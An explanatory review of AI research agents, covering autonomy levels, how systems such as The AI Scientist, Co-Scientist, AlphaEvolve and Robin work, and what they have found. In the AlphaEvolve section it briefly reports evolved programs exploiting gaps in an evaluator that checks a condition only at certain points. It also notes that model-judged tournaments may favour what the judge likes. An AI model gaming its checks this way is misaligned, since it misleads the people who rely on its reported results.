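# Automating scientific research with AI agents: what they can do, how their results are checked, how they bias science, and who governs them

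## What does it mean to automate scientific research?

Automating scientific research means giving machines the work that scientists do between having a question and publishing an answer: reading earlier papers, forming a hypothesis, designing and running experiments, analysing the results and writing them up. Machines have done parts of this work for decades. Robots pipette liquids and statistical software fits curves, but a person decides what happens next. A research agent, which developers often call an "AI scientist", is an AI system that takes over some of those decisions, using a language model to choose and carry out steps of a research task. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) require such a system to choose its next action on its own in at least one stage of the research. By that test, someone who asks a chatbot questions one at a time and acts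 on the answers is not using a research agent.

### Language models, agents, scaffolds and tools

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which words come next. It can use this ability to answer questions, summarize papers, write computer code and plan experiments. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, puts the turning point for science in late 2022, when the public got access to the chatbot ChatGPT. Most scientific AI before then did one narrow job, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins. A language model is far more general, but by itself it only produces text, so it cannot run the experiments it describes.

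An agent runs a language model in a loop in which it acts, observes the result and acts again. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie et al., 2025) breaks such a system into four parts. A planner, usually the language model, splits the problem into smaller tasks. A memory keeps earlier results. The "action space" is the set of things the agent can do, and a verifier checks each result before the agent builds on it. If a result fails the check, the planner makes a new plan and the loop runs again. The verifier can be a proof checker, a software test, a physical measurement, a human expert or just another language model, and these differ greatly in how many errors they can catch.

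The scaffold is the software around the model that keeps this loop going. It sends the model its instructions, returns the results of its actions and stores its memory. Much of a scaffold can be plain written guidance. The instructions for AutoLabs, a chemistry system that Ren and colleagues describe, include the sizes of the vials and a reminder to cap volatile solvents. The scaffold also affects an agent's measured performance. Ding and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which minor changes to the scaffolds reordered a ranking of agents.

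Tools are the programs and instruments that the scaffold lets the model operate, such as a search engine, a database, a simulator or a laboratory robot. Coscientist, a chemistry agent from 2023, had four commands, for searching the web, running Python code, consulting technical documentation and starting an experiment. The model writes a command, and the scaffold executes it and returns the output to the model as text. When the tools include a robot, a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*).

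### One study from start to finish

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the research lifecycle into eight stages. A study testing whether afternoon coffee shortens sleep would pass through all of them.

The first stage, idea generation, turns the hunch into a testable claim that people sleep less after a cup of coffee at 3 p.m. than after a cup of decaf. In the second, the literature review, the researcher finds out what earlier trials measured and how much caffeine they used. Kong and colleagues call the third stage coding and experiments. Volunteers drink coffee on some days and decaf on others, in random order, while trackers record their sleep, and a program compares the nights after coffee with the nights after decaf. In the fourth stage, the researcher presents the result in tables and figures. Kong and colleagues group these four stages as "creation".

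Writing the paper is a separate phase because it involves arranging evidence into an argument. Validation comes next. In peer review, a referee asks whether the volunteers could taste the difference, and the researcher answers in rebuttal and revision, perhaps after collecting data on more nights. In the last phase, dissemination, the researcher turns the paper into a poster, slides or a short video.

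Real studies move back and forth between these stages. The researcher may have to return to the experiment to answer the referee's question about taste. Mistakes mostly carry forward. If an agent misreads the caffeine dose in an old trial, the wrong number enters the design, the analysis and then the abstract, even if every later stage is done correctly.

Automation can cover one of these stages or nearly all of them. In the coffee study, most of the work happens on a computer, but the volunteers still have to drink the coffee and go to bed. A machine-learning experiment is itself a program, so it can run entirely on a computer. This helps explain why the first agents to go from idea to manuscript worked on machine learning.

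### From early discovery programs to language models

Researchers were trying to automate parts of science long before language models existed. DENDRAL, which a Stanford team began in the 1960s, worked out the structures of molecules from mass spectra, using rules supplied by chemists. BACON, by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues, rediscovered the form of known scientific laws by searching tables of numbers for constant ratios and products. In 1986 Don Swanson arrived at a hypothesis that nobody had published by connecting two separate bodies of literature, one on fish oil and blood viscosity and the other on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder.

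All of this worked on data or papers that already existed. King credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. The remaining step was to close the loop, so that the result of one experiment determines the next without a human deciding. King's group did this for yeast genetics in work from 2004. The group commissioned a robot called Adam at the end of 2005 and published Adam's discoveries in 2009.

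Biologists knew that yeast contains certain enzymes without knowing which genes encode them. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, explain how Adam went about finding the genes:

1. The software looked up genes that encode the enzyme in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis that this gene encodes that enzyme.
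2. From a logical model of yeast metabolism, it derived a consequence to test. A strain that lacks the gene should grow differently when it receives a particular nutrient.
3. Robot arms and liquid handlers combined strains and nutrients on plates. Adam could set up as many as 1,000 such experiments a day, and a typical one ran for four days.
4. Plate readers tracked how cloudy each culture became, and a statistical program compared the growth curves and accepted or rejected the hypothesis.

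Adam confirmed 12 of the 20 hypotheses it formed about 13 enzymes. The researchers verified three of the 12 by hand and found evidence for six more in the literature. They also found a mistake in Adam's conclusion that one gene encodes an enzyme called glutaminase. The growth experiments supported that conclusion, but the gene also encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth curves. Adam's model of the cell could not represent that kind of regulation, so Adam never generated this alternative explanation.

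The group also recorded Adam's investigations in a formal logical language that other programs can read, and made the records public. They contain over 10,000 linked elements, from hypotheses down to observations. Ding and colleagues say the design of this generation of robots makes their claims auditable.

Adam's successor, Eve, looked for drugs. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes its three modes of working. Eve first tests a random part of a chemical library, then retests the promising compounds at several doses, and then fits a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its structure. Eve uses the model to pick the next 64 compounds to test, favouring those with high predicted activity and those with the most uncertain predictions. King treats this as the origin of the self-driving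 laboratory, in which software chooses experiments and robots perform them.

Eve's best-documented find is that the anti-cancer compound TNP-470 blocks an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* about 1,000 times more strongly than it blocks the human version. Eve found this by screening some 1,600 known drugs in its first two modes, without the learning loop. The automation was useful, but a conventional screening robot could have found the same thing. *Automating the Practice of Science* (2024) ranks another result higher, that triclosan, an antimicrobial in toothpaste, may help against malaria.

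Language models changed what such a system could work on. Adam could state only hypotheses that its logical model of yeast could express, whereas a language model can propose a hypothesis about anything, but in prose, which has no built-in check. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) dates the first phase of this work to 2022–2023, when researchers automated separate parts of the research process. Coscientist, which drove robotic liquid handlers, belongs to this phase. In 2024 The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, combined the parts into one run that went from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper for roughly $15. Since 2025 developers have worked on scale, on results that matter to a field, and on collaboration with people.

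### How the surveys sort the field

By 2026 there were several surveys of research agents, and they cut the field along different lines.

A 2025 survey by Zheng and colleagues sorts AI research systems by autonomy into tools, analysts and scientists. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, explains that a tool does a defined task under supervision, an analyst works through data within limits that people have set, and a scientist comes up with hypotheses and new questions unprompted. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), groups systems by scientific domain instead, with chapters on the life sciences, chemistry, materials and physics, so a chemist can find what exists for chemistry.

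Tie and colleagues divide the research workflow into six stages, from literature review to the finished paper, and find that most systems do well at two or three of them. Kong and colleagues' lifecycle phases also cover peer review and dissemination. Ding and colleagues sort systems by what an outsider can audit. For each system, they record whether the developers released the code and the execution traces (the full logs of what the agent did), whether they disclosed how they selected the reported result, and where humans stepped in.

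Where the line is drawn matters because surveys can classify the same system differently. Wei and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a 2023 agent that gives a language model a set of expert chemistry tools, as an example of full agentic discovery, where the AI runs the whole cycle with minimal human intervention. Ding and colleagues place it one level below the closed loop and note that humans could intervene at each step. Their description is more useful to anyone deciding how far to trust a result.

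### Levels of autonomy

Ding and colleagues grade autonomy from L0 to L5. They treat the two lowest levels as background and classified no systems at those levels. They regard L5 as an aspiration.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, assistive | Helps when a person asks | None coded; a chatbot that polishes a paragraph would fit |
| L1, tool-augmented | Can search and write code while a person directs the work | None coded; a coding assistant under step-by-step direction would fit |
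| L2, stage-local | Completes one bounded stage by itself | SWE-agent, which writes and runs code to solve software problems |
| L3, pipeline | Chains several stages together | ChemCrow |
| L4, mechanical closed loop | Feeds results back to improve an internal score | The AI Scientist |
| L4, validated closed loop | Revises a hypothesis against an outside check | CAMEO, a materials-science platform from 2020 |
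| L5, open-ended | Conducts open-ended research | None |

The split at L4, between mechanical and validated loops, matters most. Suppose an agent runs the coffee study. If it reruns its analysis with new settings until the statistical fit improves, the loop is mechanical, because results feed into the next step without being tested against anything outside the program. If new nights of sleep data determine which hypothesis survives and what the agent tests next, the loop is validated.

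Ding and colleagues found nine systems at L4. Seven were mechanical. For another, Claw AI Lab, the developers claimed a closed loop but released nothing that showed the feedback at work. Only CAMEO, which predates language-model agents, passed the test, because a physical measurement selects its next experiment. ChatBattery, an agent for battery materials, ends in a real chemical synthesis, but Ding and colleagues put it at L3 because the synthesis confirms a final candidate and does not steer the search. They did not code Adam, but it would probably have qualified, since growth measurements decided which of its hypotheses stood.

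These labels are rough. A second coder independently graded ten of the systems and agreed with the first on the autonomy level only half the time, though they agreed 90% of the time on which materials the developers had released. The second coder read only the abstracts, which seldom say where humans intervened, so careful readers may disagree less than this suggests. Still, a reader who knows a system only from its abstract has little reason to trust its level.

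The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. King argues that the field should use one autonomy framework, and proposes another scale from 0 to 5. A closed loop is level 3 on King's scale, but Ding and colleagues use L3 for a pipeline that need not have a loop. A developer's claim to have built a "level 3" system therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale the developer is using.

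### Automating tasks and automating judgement

Ding and colleagues base their levels on five separate questions about a system. Who picks the problem or the next action? Who decides whether a result is new, valid and sufficiently supported? Does the system run experiments without approval for each step? Does it revise its hypotheses when results come in? Do its developers disclose enough for others to check? Only the second question is about judgement, and a system can do very well on the other four even if someone else, or nobody, makes that judgement.

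In the coffee study, the tasks include finding the earlier trials, randomising the days and computing the difference in sleep. It takes judgement to decide whether a wrist tracker measures sleep well enough for the purpose, whether a difference of six minutes means anything, and whether the question was worth studying. An agent can complete every task and produce a tidy manuscript without settling any of those three points. ChemCrow's developers had a similar problem when they used the language model GPT-4 to grade the system's output, because GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

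Researchers disagree about how much judgement machines have already taken over. Jedlička argues that the human role can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it, and that people no longer necessarily make the main creative contribution. Kong and colleagues surveyed work up to June 2026 and found agents dependable on structured tasks with checkable answers but fragile on tasks that require scientific judgement. The two positions are closer than they sound, because an agent may well supply the decisive idea and still need someone else to establish that it is right.

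Company figures show the same gap between doing the work and being in charge of it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes the AI developer Anthropic on its own research and development. Anthropic's model Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work and "leads" 26% of it, but does none of the measured work fully autonomously.

More autonomy does not necessarily make the science better. King distinguishes autonomy from capability, reliability and significance, and notes that a tightly restricted system may make an important discovery while a fully independent one produces trivial or wrong work. Adam's error with the glutaminase gene is an example of autonomy without reliability. The robot carried out every step from hypothesis to statistics without help, but biologists who knew about the gene's other role had to spot a second explanation for the result.

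## How does a research agent carry out a study?

A research agent generates many candidate ideas, programs, drugs or experiments and keeps a few. Some designs use another language model to select which ones to take further, while others use scoring code or a measuring instrument. In every design people at least choose the question, and they often also choose which results to pursue.

### The AI Scientist's pipeline

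The AI Scientist turns a topic in machine learning into a finished paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. One starts from working code that a person supplies, such as a script that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The other writes its code from scratch and takes from several hours to more than 15 hours per paper.

The system begins by building an archive of ideas, prompting a language model to add variations on the ideas already there. In the version with a code template, each entry has a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan and the model's own scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. To check novelty further, the system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, for up to ten rounds, refining its query as it goes, and discards ideas that are too close to existing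 work. The search may miss an old idea that goes by an unfamiliar name.

In the version without a template, the experiments go through four stages, each with its own stopping rule:

1. A preliminary investigation ends when a basic prototype runs.
2. Hyperparameter tuning, which adjusts settings such as the learning rate, ends when training has levelled off and the code works on at least two datasets.
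3. The main experiments continue until the computing budget for the stage runs out.
4. Ablation studies, which remove or change one component at a time to find out what it contributes, also continue until the budget runs out.

Within each stage, the system searches a tree in which every node is one experiment, with its plan, code, results and plots. A language model writes the plan and the code, and the system then runs the code for at most an hour. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy and saves the error message. If it doesn't crash, a model that can read images inspects the plots, and the system also marks the node as buggy if a plot has a problem such as a missing legend or a nonsensical axis.

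The system then extends several nodes in parallel. With a fixed probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, it uses a model to pick a working node based on performance, how training progressed and the quality of the plots, then tries to improve that node. At the end of the stage, a model selects the most promising node, which becomes the root of the next stage's tree.

Lu and colleagues show one such tree, from a study of image classifiers that rely on an easy but misleading cue. In the root experiment, the agent coloured handwritten digits so that the colour hinted at the digit, then tested whether slowing learning in parts of the network would make it depend less on colour. In later nodes, the agent fixed a crash, tuned the strength of the intervention and added datasets of celebrity faces and birds. In the last ones, it varied individual parts of the method.

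Always carrying the best node forward favours lucky runs. The system can partly correct for this by repeating an experiment with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and reporting the mean and spread of the results.

To write the paper, a model fills in a conference template using the notes and plots from the experiments. It searches Semantic Scholar for literature in 20 rounds and writes a justification for each paper it might cite. An automated reviewer then writes five separate reviews, following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A final call to the model combines the reviews into a decision to accept or reject the paper.

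Language models perform nearly every check in this pipeline. The main exceptions are the Python interpreter, which shows whether the code runs, and the performance figures the code computes. Neither can show that the code tests the paper's hypothesis, and Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea among the common failures. The published version used models from 2024 and 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 for ideas and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for code, so newer models may fail less often.

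People choose the research area and supply the code template or a list of example datasets, and the system can then run alone. However, when the researchers prepared papers for a workshop, they picked the most promising outputs at each stage and checked that the code matched the idea. They did not edit the papers. The system can only do experiments that run on a computer. Sakana AI expects others to adapt the design to other fields.

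### Co-Scientist's tournament

Google's Co-Scientist stops before the experiment. It produces a ranked list of hypotheses, with proposals for testing them, and scientists decide which to take into the laboratory. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, built it from several agents that all run on Google's Gemini 2.0 models but have different instructions. A scientist describes the research goal in ordinary language, and a Supervisor agent shares out the work:

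- The Generation agent reads papers on the web and proposes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts.
- The Reflection agent acts as a referee. It quickly discards hypotheses with obvious flaws, then searches the literature on the rest. For a deeper check it splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and evaluates each one separately.
- The Ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs.
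- The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or repairing the leading ones. It leaves the originals in place, so a revised hypothesis has to win its own matches.
- The Proximity agent works out which hypotheses are similar, which helps to remove duplicates and arrange matches.
- The Meta-review agent summarises the criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

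The Meta-review agent lets the system improve during a run without retraining the model. Suppose the goal is a drug for ALS, a disease of the motor neurons, and one review in ten overlooks that a candidate cannot pass from the blood into the brain. In its summary, the Meta-review agent tells the Reflection agent to check this every time.

The Reflection agent, which acts as the referee, depends heavily on web search. When Gottweis and colleagues gave it ideas that were already published, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

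In each match, the Ranking agent decides which of two hypotheses is better, considering novelty, correctness and testability. Leading hypotheses get a simulated debate of several turns, and lower-ranked ones a single comparison. The result then changes both ratings according to the Elo system, which comes from chess:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R) / 400))

R' = R + K(S − E)

R is the hypothesis's current rating and R' is its new one. S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. E is the expected score, the hypothesis's chance of winning based on its current rating and its opponent's. K sets how far a single match can move a rating.

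A new hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts with a rating of 1200. Suppose it is compared with one rated 1400, and take K = 32 for illustration. The 200-point gap gives E = 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If the new hypothesis wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, which raises it to 1224 and lowers its opponent to 1376. If it loses, its rating drops by only about 8 points, because a loss was already the more likely result.

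A model can choose the better of two hypotheses more easily than it can mark each one out of ten, because marking requires it to apply the same standard every time. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes another multi-agent system that uses an Elo tournament for this reason. The resulting ranking can be stable even if single judgements are noisy.

### What an Elo rating measures

A hypothesis's tournament rating summarises how often a model preferred it, and over which opponents. The rating is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, because one hypothesis will rank first even if all of them are wrong. A rating of 1400 is also meaningful only within its own tournament, since the same hypothesis would score lower against stronger opponents.

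Gottweis and colleagues found that, across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses kept rising as it spent more time on a problem. They also note that these ratings are not based on independent ground truth. Later hypotheses may have been rated higher because they were better science, or because they were closer to what the judging model tends to rate highly. The second explanation is possible because the Meta-review agent passes the judge's recurring criticisms to the agents that write the next hypotheses. Ding and colleagues make the general objection that tournaments, debates and reviewer agents all rely on one model grading another.

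Biomedical researchers ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but four equally good systems would each average 2.5, so this small comparison is only weak evidence that Co-Scientist's outputs were better.

The system was also weak at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones in its reviews. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its reviews scored 0.521 on the team's own test set, and 0.597 with feedback from the Meta-review agent. The models dated from early 2025, and stronger ones would probably do better, but they would still judge hypotheses by argument, without testing them.

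The tournament is therefore best seen as a way to decide what experts should read first. In a study of leukaemia drugs, an expert spent less than an hour writing the research goal, and the final review and selection took about three hours. In one part of that work, oncologists reviewed the 30 top-ranked candidates and chose five for tests on cell cultures. People ran these tests, which served as the verifier.

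### Evolving programs with AlphaEvolve

For some problems a computer can score the answers, so no model has to judge them. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, works on problems of this kind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, ask the user for a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluation function, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. If the task is to find the largest network of points and lines with a certain property, the function runs the program, checks that the resulting network has the property and returns its size. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

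1. It draws a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes an edit to the parent.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the new program through the evaluation function.
5. It stores the new program with its score, so that promising programs can become parents in their turn.

This resembles natural selection, except that the mutations are not random. The model reads the code and makes a change that would plausibly help.

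AlphaEvolve keeps good programs of different kinds, because always choosing the best one as the parent would soon fill the database with near-copies of it. To maintain this variety, it uses ideas from "island" models, in which separate populations evolve side by side. It also combines two language models, getting many edits from the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash and fewer but better ones from the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro.

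Weaker, cheaper models can sometimes improve an agent's results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheap ones. The paper suggests that the cheap models add variety.

To find good mathematical objects, Georgiev and colleagues usually evolved programs that search for them, rather than programs that output them directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. A single slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Programs that make large changes tend to do well early on, and those that make fine adjustments tend to do well later.

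The team also used a "generalizer mode", in which one program must solve the problem at many sizes. This is harder, but a program that succeeds may contain a pattern that mathematicians can recognise and prove.

The evaluation function is the verifier, so a persuasive explanation cannot raise a solution's score. But the search will exploit any gap between the function and the real problem. Georgiev and colleagues saw this where a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at certain points. For example, if a curve must never fall below zero, a program can score well with a curve that dips below zero between those points. Novikov and colleagues closed a similar gap in their search for faster ways to multiply matrices. Their evaluator rounds the numbers in a candidate solution to the nearest whole or half number before testing it, so an approximate answer cannot pass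 as an exact one.

People do much of the work by defining the problem well. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues needed, on average, at most a few hours to set up a problem. Their setup may have been faster because most of their problems came from the literature and already asked for the largest or smallest value of some quantity.

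Advice during the search can also improve results. On one geometry problem, AlphaEvolve found only mediocre constructions until the mathematicians told it how good a construction was possible, without explaining how to build one. The results improved immediately and eventually reached the known standard. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a subject expert used it.

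AlphaEvolve is now also a commercial product, and the user still supplies working code and the measures of success, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*. The method can also be used without Google's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The method does need an automatic score, and Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require experiments by hand.

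### AutoScientists and teams without a planner

A team of agents can also use an automatic score to coordinate its work. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) does this without a central planner. Many multi-agent systems use a planner to divide up the problem at the start, before anyone knows which directions will turn out well. The standard *AutoScientists* team has three analyst agents and six experiment agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They coordinate through shared files, which hold the best program so far (called the champion), a log of every experiment and a discussion forum.

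At the start of a run, the agents study the task, propose directions, criticise one another's proposals and form teams, each with its own direction. The analysts then read the log and add proposed experiments to their team's queue. The experiment agents take proposals from the queue, make the change to the champion's code, train the model and post the result. Criticising proposals first lets the agents drop weak ideas before using compute to test them.

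Failures go into a registry of dead ends that every team can read. If a team runs about ten experiments without an improvement, the agents reopen the discussion and may merge, split or replace teams.

A small improvement may be due to chance, because training the same program with another random seed gives a slightly different score. The researchers measure this variation first. When a gain is small enough to be noise, the agents repeat the experiment with a second seed before they accept the new program as the best version so far. One repeat is a modest safeguard, because in a long run some weak changes will score well twice by chance.

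Gao and colleagues compared the AutoScientists team with Autoresearch, a single agent, giving both the same language model and computing budget for experiments. When the task was to improve the training of a small language model, AutoScientists needed 34 experiments to reach a level that took Autoresearch 65. On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, AutoScientists reached on average the 74th percentile of a leaderboard of human entries, compared with the 66th for Autoresearch. The standard errors were 6 and 7 points, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

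People supply the task, the data and the measure of success, called the verifier. During the run, the agents compute this measure on data they did not use for training. For most of the biomedical tasks, an outside program then grades the final model against answers the agents never had access to. This protects against a model that fits only the data the agents had, but it does not help if the measure itself poorly reflects what biologists want to know.

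### Choosing the next experiment in a self-driving laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, the score comes from an instrument, and each measurement takes time and materials. Trying thousands of variants, as AlphaEvolve does, is seldom practical, so choosing the next experiment well matters more.

The software first fits a statistical model to the measurements so far. For each untested candidate, the model predicts a value and estimates the uncertainty, which is larger for candidates unlike anything the laboratory has measured. A rule combines the two numbers into a score. Robots make and measure the candidate with the highest score, the software adds the result to its data, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out or a candidate is good enough.

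A simple rule adds the uncertainty to the predicted value. Suppose the laboratory is looking for a battery material and has two candidates, with performance on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Candidate | Predicted value | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The laboratory makes B, although the model predicts that A will perform better. Testing A would probably just confirm that prediction. B might perform much better than A, and even a bad result would improve the predictions for similar materials. If B measures 0.45, little uncertainty about it remains, and the laboratory makes A next.

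In practice the rule usually multiplies the uncertainty by a weight. With a weight of 1, the laboratory picks B, as above. With a weight of 0.5, it picks A, which scores 0.625 to B's 0.60. A and B tie at a weight of two thirds. Raising the weight shifts the laboratory from exploiting what it already knows towards exploring. The robot Eve balanced exploitation and exploration in a similar way when it chose its batches of compounds.

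Nobody has to approve the individual experiments, but people still choose which candidates the system may consider, what it measures, how much it explores and which reactions are too dangerous to try. They also stock and repair the laboratory.

The verifier is a physical measurement, which plausible text cannot change. A measurement can still support the wrong conclusion, as Adam's growth curves did for the glutaminase gene. A laboratory can also measure the wrong thing. For example, one that maximises a battery's capacity on the first day may choose a material that fails within a month.

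None of this requires a language model, but one could add ideas from the literature, including candidates that nobody thought to put on the list. Lu and colleagues and Gottweis and colleagues both leave connecting their systems to an automated laboratory for future work.

### Robin's division of labour

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, connects language-model agents to laboratory experiments that people carry out. It uses different agents for reading and data analysis (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, *Robin*, 2025). Crow writes concise literature summaries, and Falcon writes detailed ones. Finch analyses experimental data by writing and running code.

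The user enters the name of a disease. Robin asks Crow general questions about it, proposes ten mechanisms that might cause it, and has Crow write a report describing a laboratory test for each mechanism. A language model compares the reports in pairs, and the test in the winning report becomes the experiment. Robin then proposes 30 drugs to try in that experiment, Falcon writes a report on each, and the language model ranks them.

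To treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, Robin proposed looking for drugs that help cells at the back of the eye absorb and clear away debris. The researchers tested the top five candidates and uploaded the data for Finch to analyse. Robin used the results to propose a second round of candidates, and the researchers tested ten of those.

Robin ranks candidates by comparing them in pairs. For thirty drugs, its judge compares a random 300 of the 435 possible pairs. Robin then uses the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives each candidate a strength s and sets the probability that A beats B at s_A / (s_A + s_B). The software finds the strengths that best fit all the results together. Unlike ratings in the related Elo system, these strengths don't depend on the order of the comparisons.

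The judge in this study was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with instructions that another model had derived from experts' comparisons. On average, 7.25 of its top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten. When given the same pair again, it made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. This consistency makes the ranking stable, but a consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake.

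Robin originally chose which agent to call next. It almost always called them in the same order, so the developers switched to a fixed sequence. Finch still chooses its own steps within an analysis.

People do more here than in a self-driving laboratory. They review the ranked drugs, turn Robin's outline into a working protocol, run the experiment and tell Finch what type of analysis to do. Finch relies heavily on experts' instructions to give dependable results. The researchers also replaced the material Robin had suggested for the cells to absorb with fluorescent beads, which were easier to get.

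The cell experiment is the verifier, but Robin relies on Finch to analyze the results. Analyzing biological data involves choices, such as where to draw the line between living cells and debris, and two runs of Finch on the same data can differ. Robin can therefore launch ten runs and combine their results into a consensus. This reduces the influence of one odd run but does not correct a poor choice repeated in all ten.

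A person who repeats an agent's analysis can get a different result. For the glaucoma drug ripasudil, Finch calculated that treated cells absorbed 7.5 times as much as untreated cells, while a human analyst calculated 1.75 times as much. Both found that the drug had an effect, but Finch's figure was more than four times the analyst's. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the methods as similar, apart from a background correction that made little difference, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

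## What have research agents discovered so far?

### Drug candidates

Robin's main discovery is ripasudil, the drug on which Finch and a human analyst got such different figures. Nobody had proposed it for dry macular degeneration before, according to Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026). Robin chose the drug and the process to target, the clearing of debris in the eye, and people ran the experiments. Robin then suggested a follow-up experiment to find out how the drug works. Ghareeb and colleagues report that treated cells in this experiment had a more active gene for ABCA1, a protein that pumps fats out of cells and may itself be a drug target.

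The confirmation came from cultured cells, which absorbed more fluorescent beads when given ripasudil. This supports the idea that the drug affects the process Robin picked, but nobody knows yet whether speeding up that process would save anyone's sight. Robin could also follow only certain leads by itself. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) notes that Finch handled only two types of data: RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is, and flow cytometry, which measures cells one at a time.

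Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He picked two based on a literature review and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and also promoted regeneration, as Google DeepMind reports in *Conjecture Machines* (2026).

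Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. If two of the five work and chance alone decided who picked which, both would be among Co-Scientist's three picks 3 times out of 10. The two drugs are still worth following up.

Co-Scientist proposed single drugs and combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose which candidates to test, and experiments on cell lines suggested a benefit. A cell line is a population of cells that has adapted to growing in a dish, so it can respond to a drug quite differently from a tumour in a patient. Wei and colleagues describe an agent called OriGene that proposed GPR160 as a drug target for liver cancer and ARG2 for colorectal cancer. Tests on systems derived from patients, which are somewhat closer to the disease than cell lines, supported both targets.

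Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that the hypotheses from Co-Scientist and Robin are mostly simple claims that a particular drug will work for a particular disease. These are comparatively easy to test, since a laboratory can add the drug to cells and measure what happens.

### How resistance spreads between bacteria

Co-Scientist's most famous result is an explanation that researchers had already supported with experiments. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of mobile DNA elements spreads antibiotic resistance from one bacterial species to another. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five ranked explanations within two days. The top one matched the team's own, which was that the elements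 pick up tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether the system had read files on the laboratory's computers, and Google replied that it had not.

The objection is that the laboratory's earlier papers already pointed to the answer. In 2023, Alqurainy and colleagues from the same laboratory reported that these elements make their own protein shells but take tails from viruses to spread. The remaining step was to propose that the tails come from viruses that infect different species, which would explain how the elements cross between hosts. Co-Scientist searches the literature, and Penadés had already narrowed the problem to a question worth asking.

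The objection seems right to me about novelty, but it doesn't explain why the system ranked the correct step above four alternatives.

Google DeepMind says the insight would have saved the team years. It might have shortened the search, but Co-Scientist did none of the experiments, and the team would still have had to do them.

### Yeast, viral enzymes and designed proteins

King's group, now at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, has added language models and automated reasoning to the robot Eve and used it to study baker's yeast. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes the system as a closed loop. The researchers supply information on the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with earlier studies. The system then picks questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and revises its hypotheses.

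Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues published the underlying study, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, in the Journal of the Royal Society Interface. They found, among other things, that glutamate strengthens the growth-slowing effect of spermine and that aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. Experiments with automated cell cultures confirmed the findings. These are small discoveries, and King says people remain essential for setting priorities and judging what a finding means.

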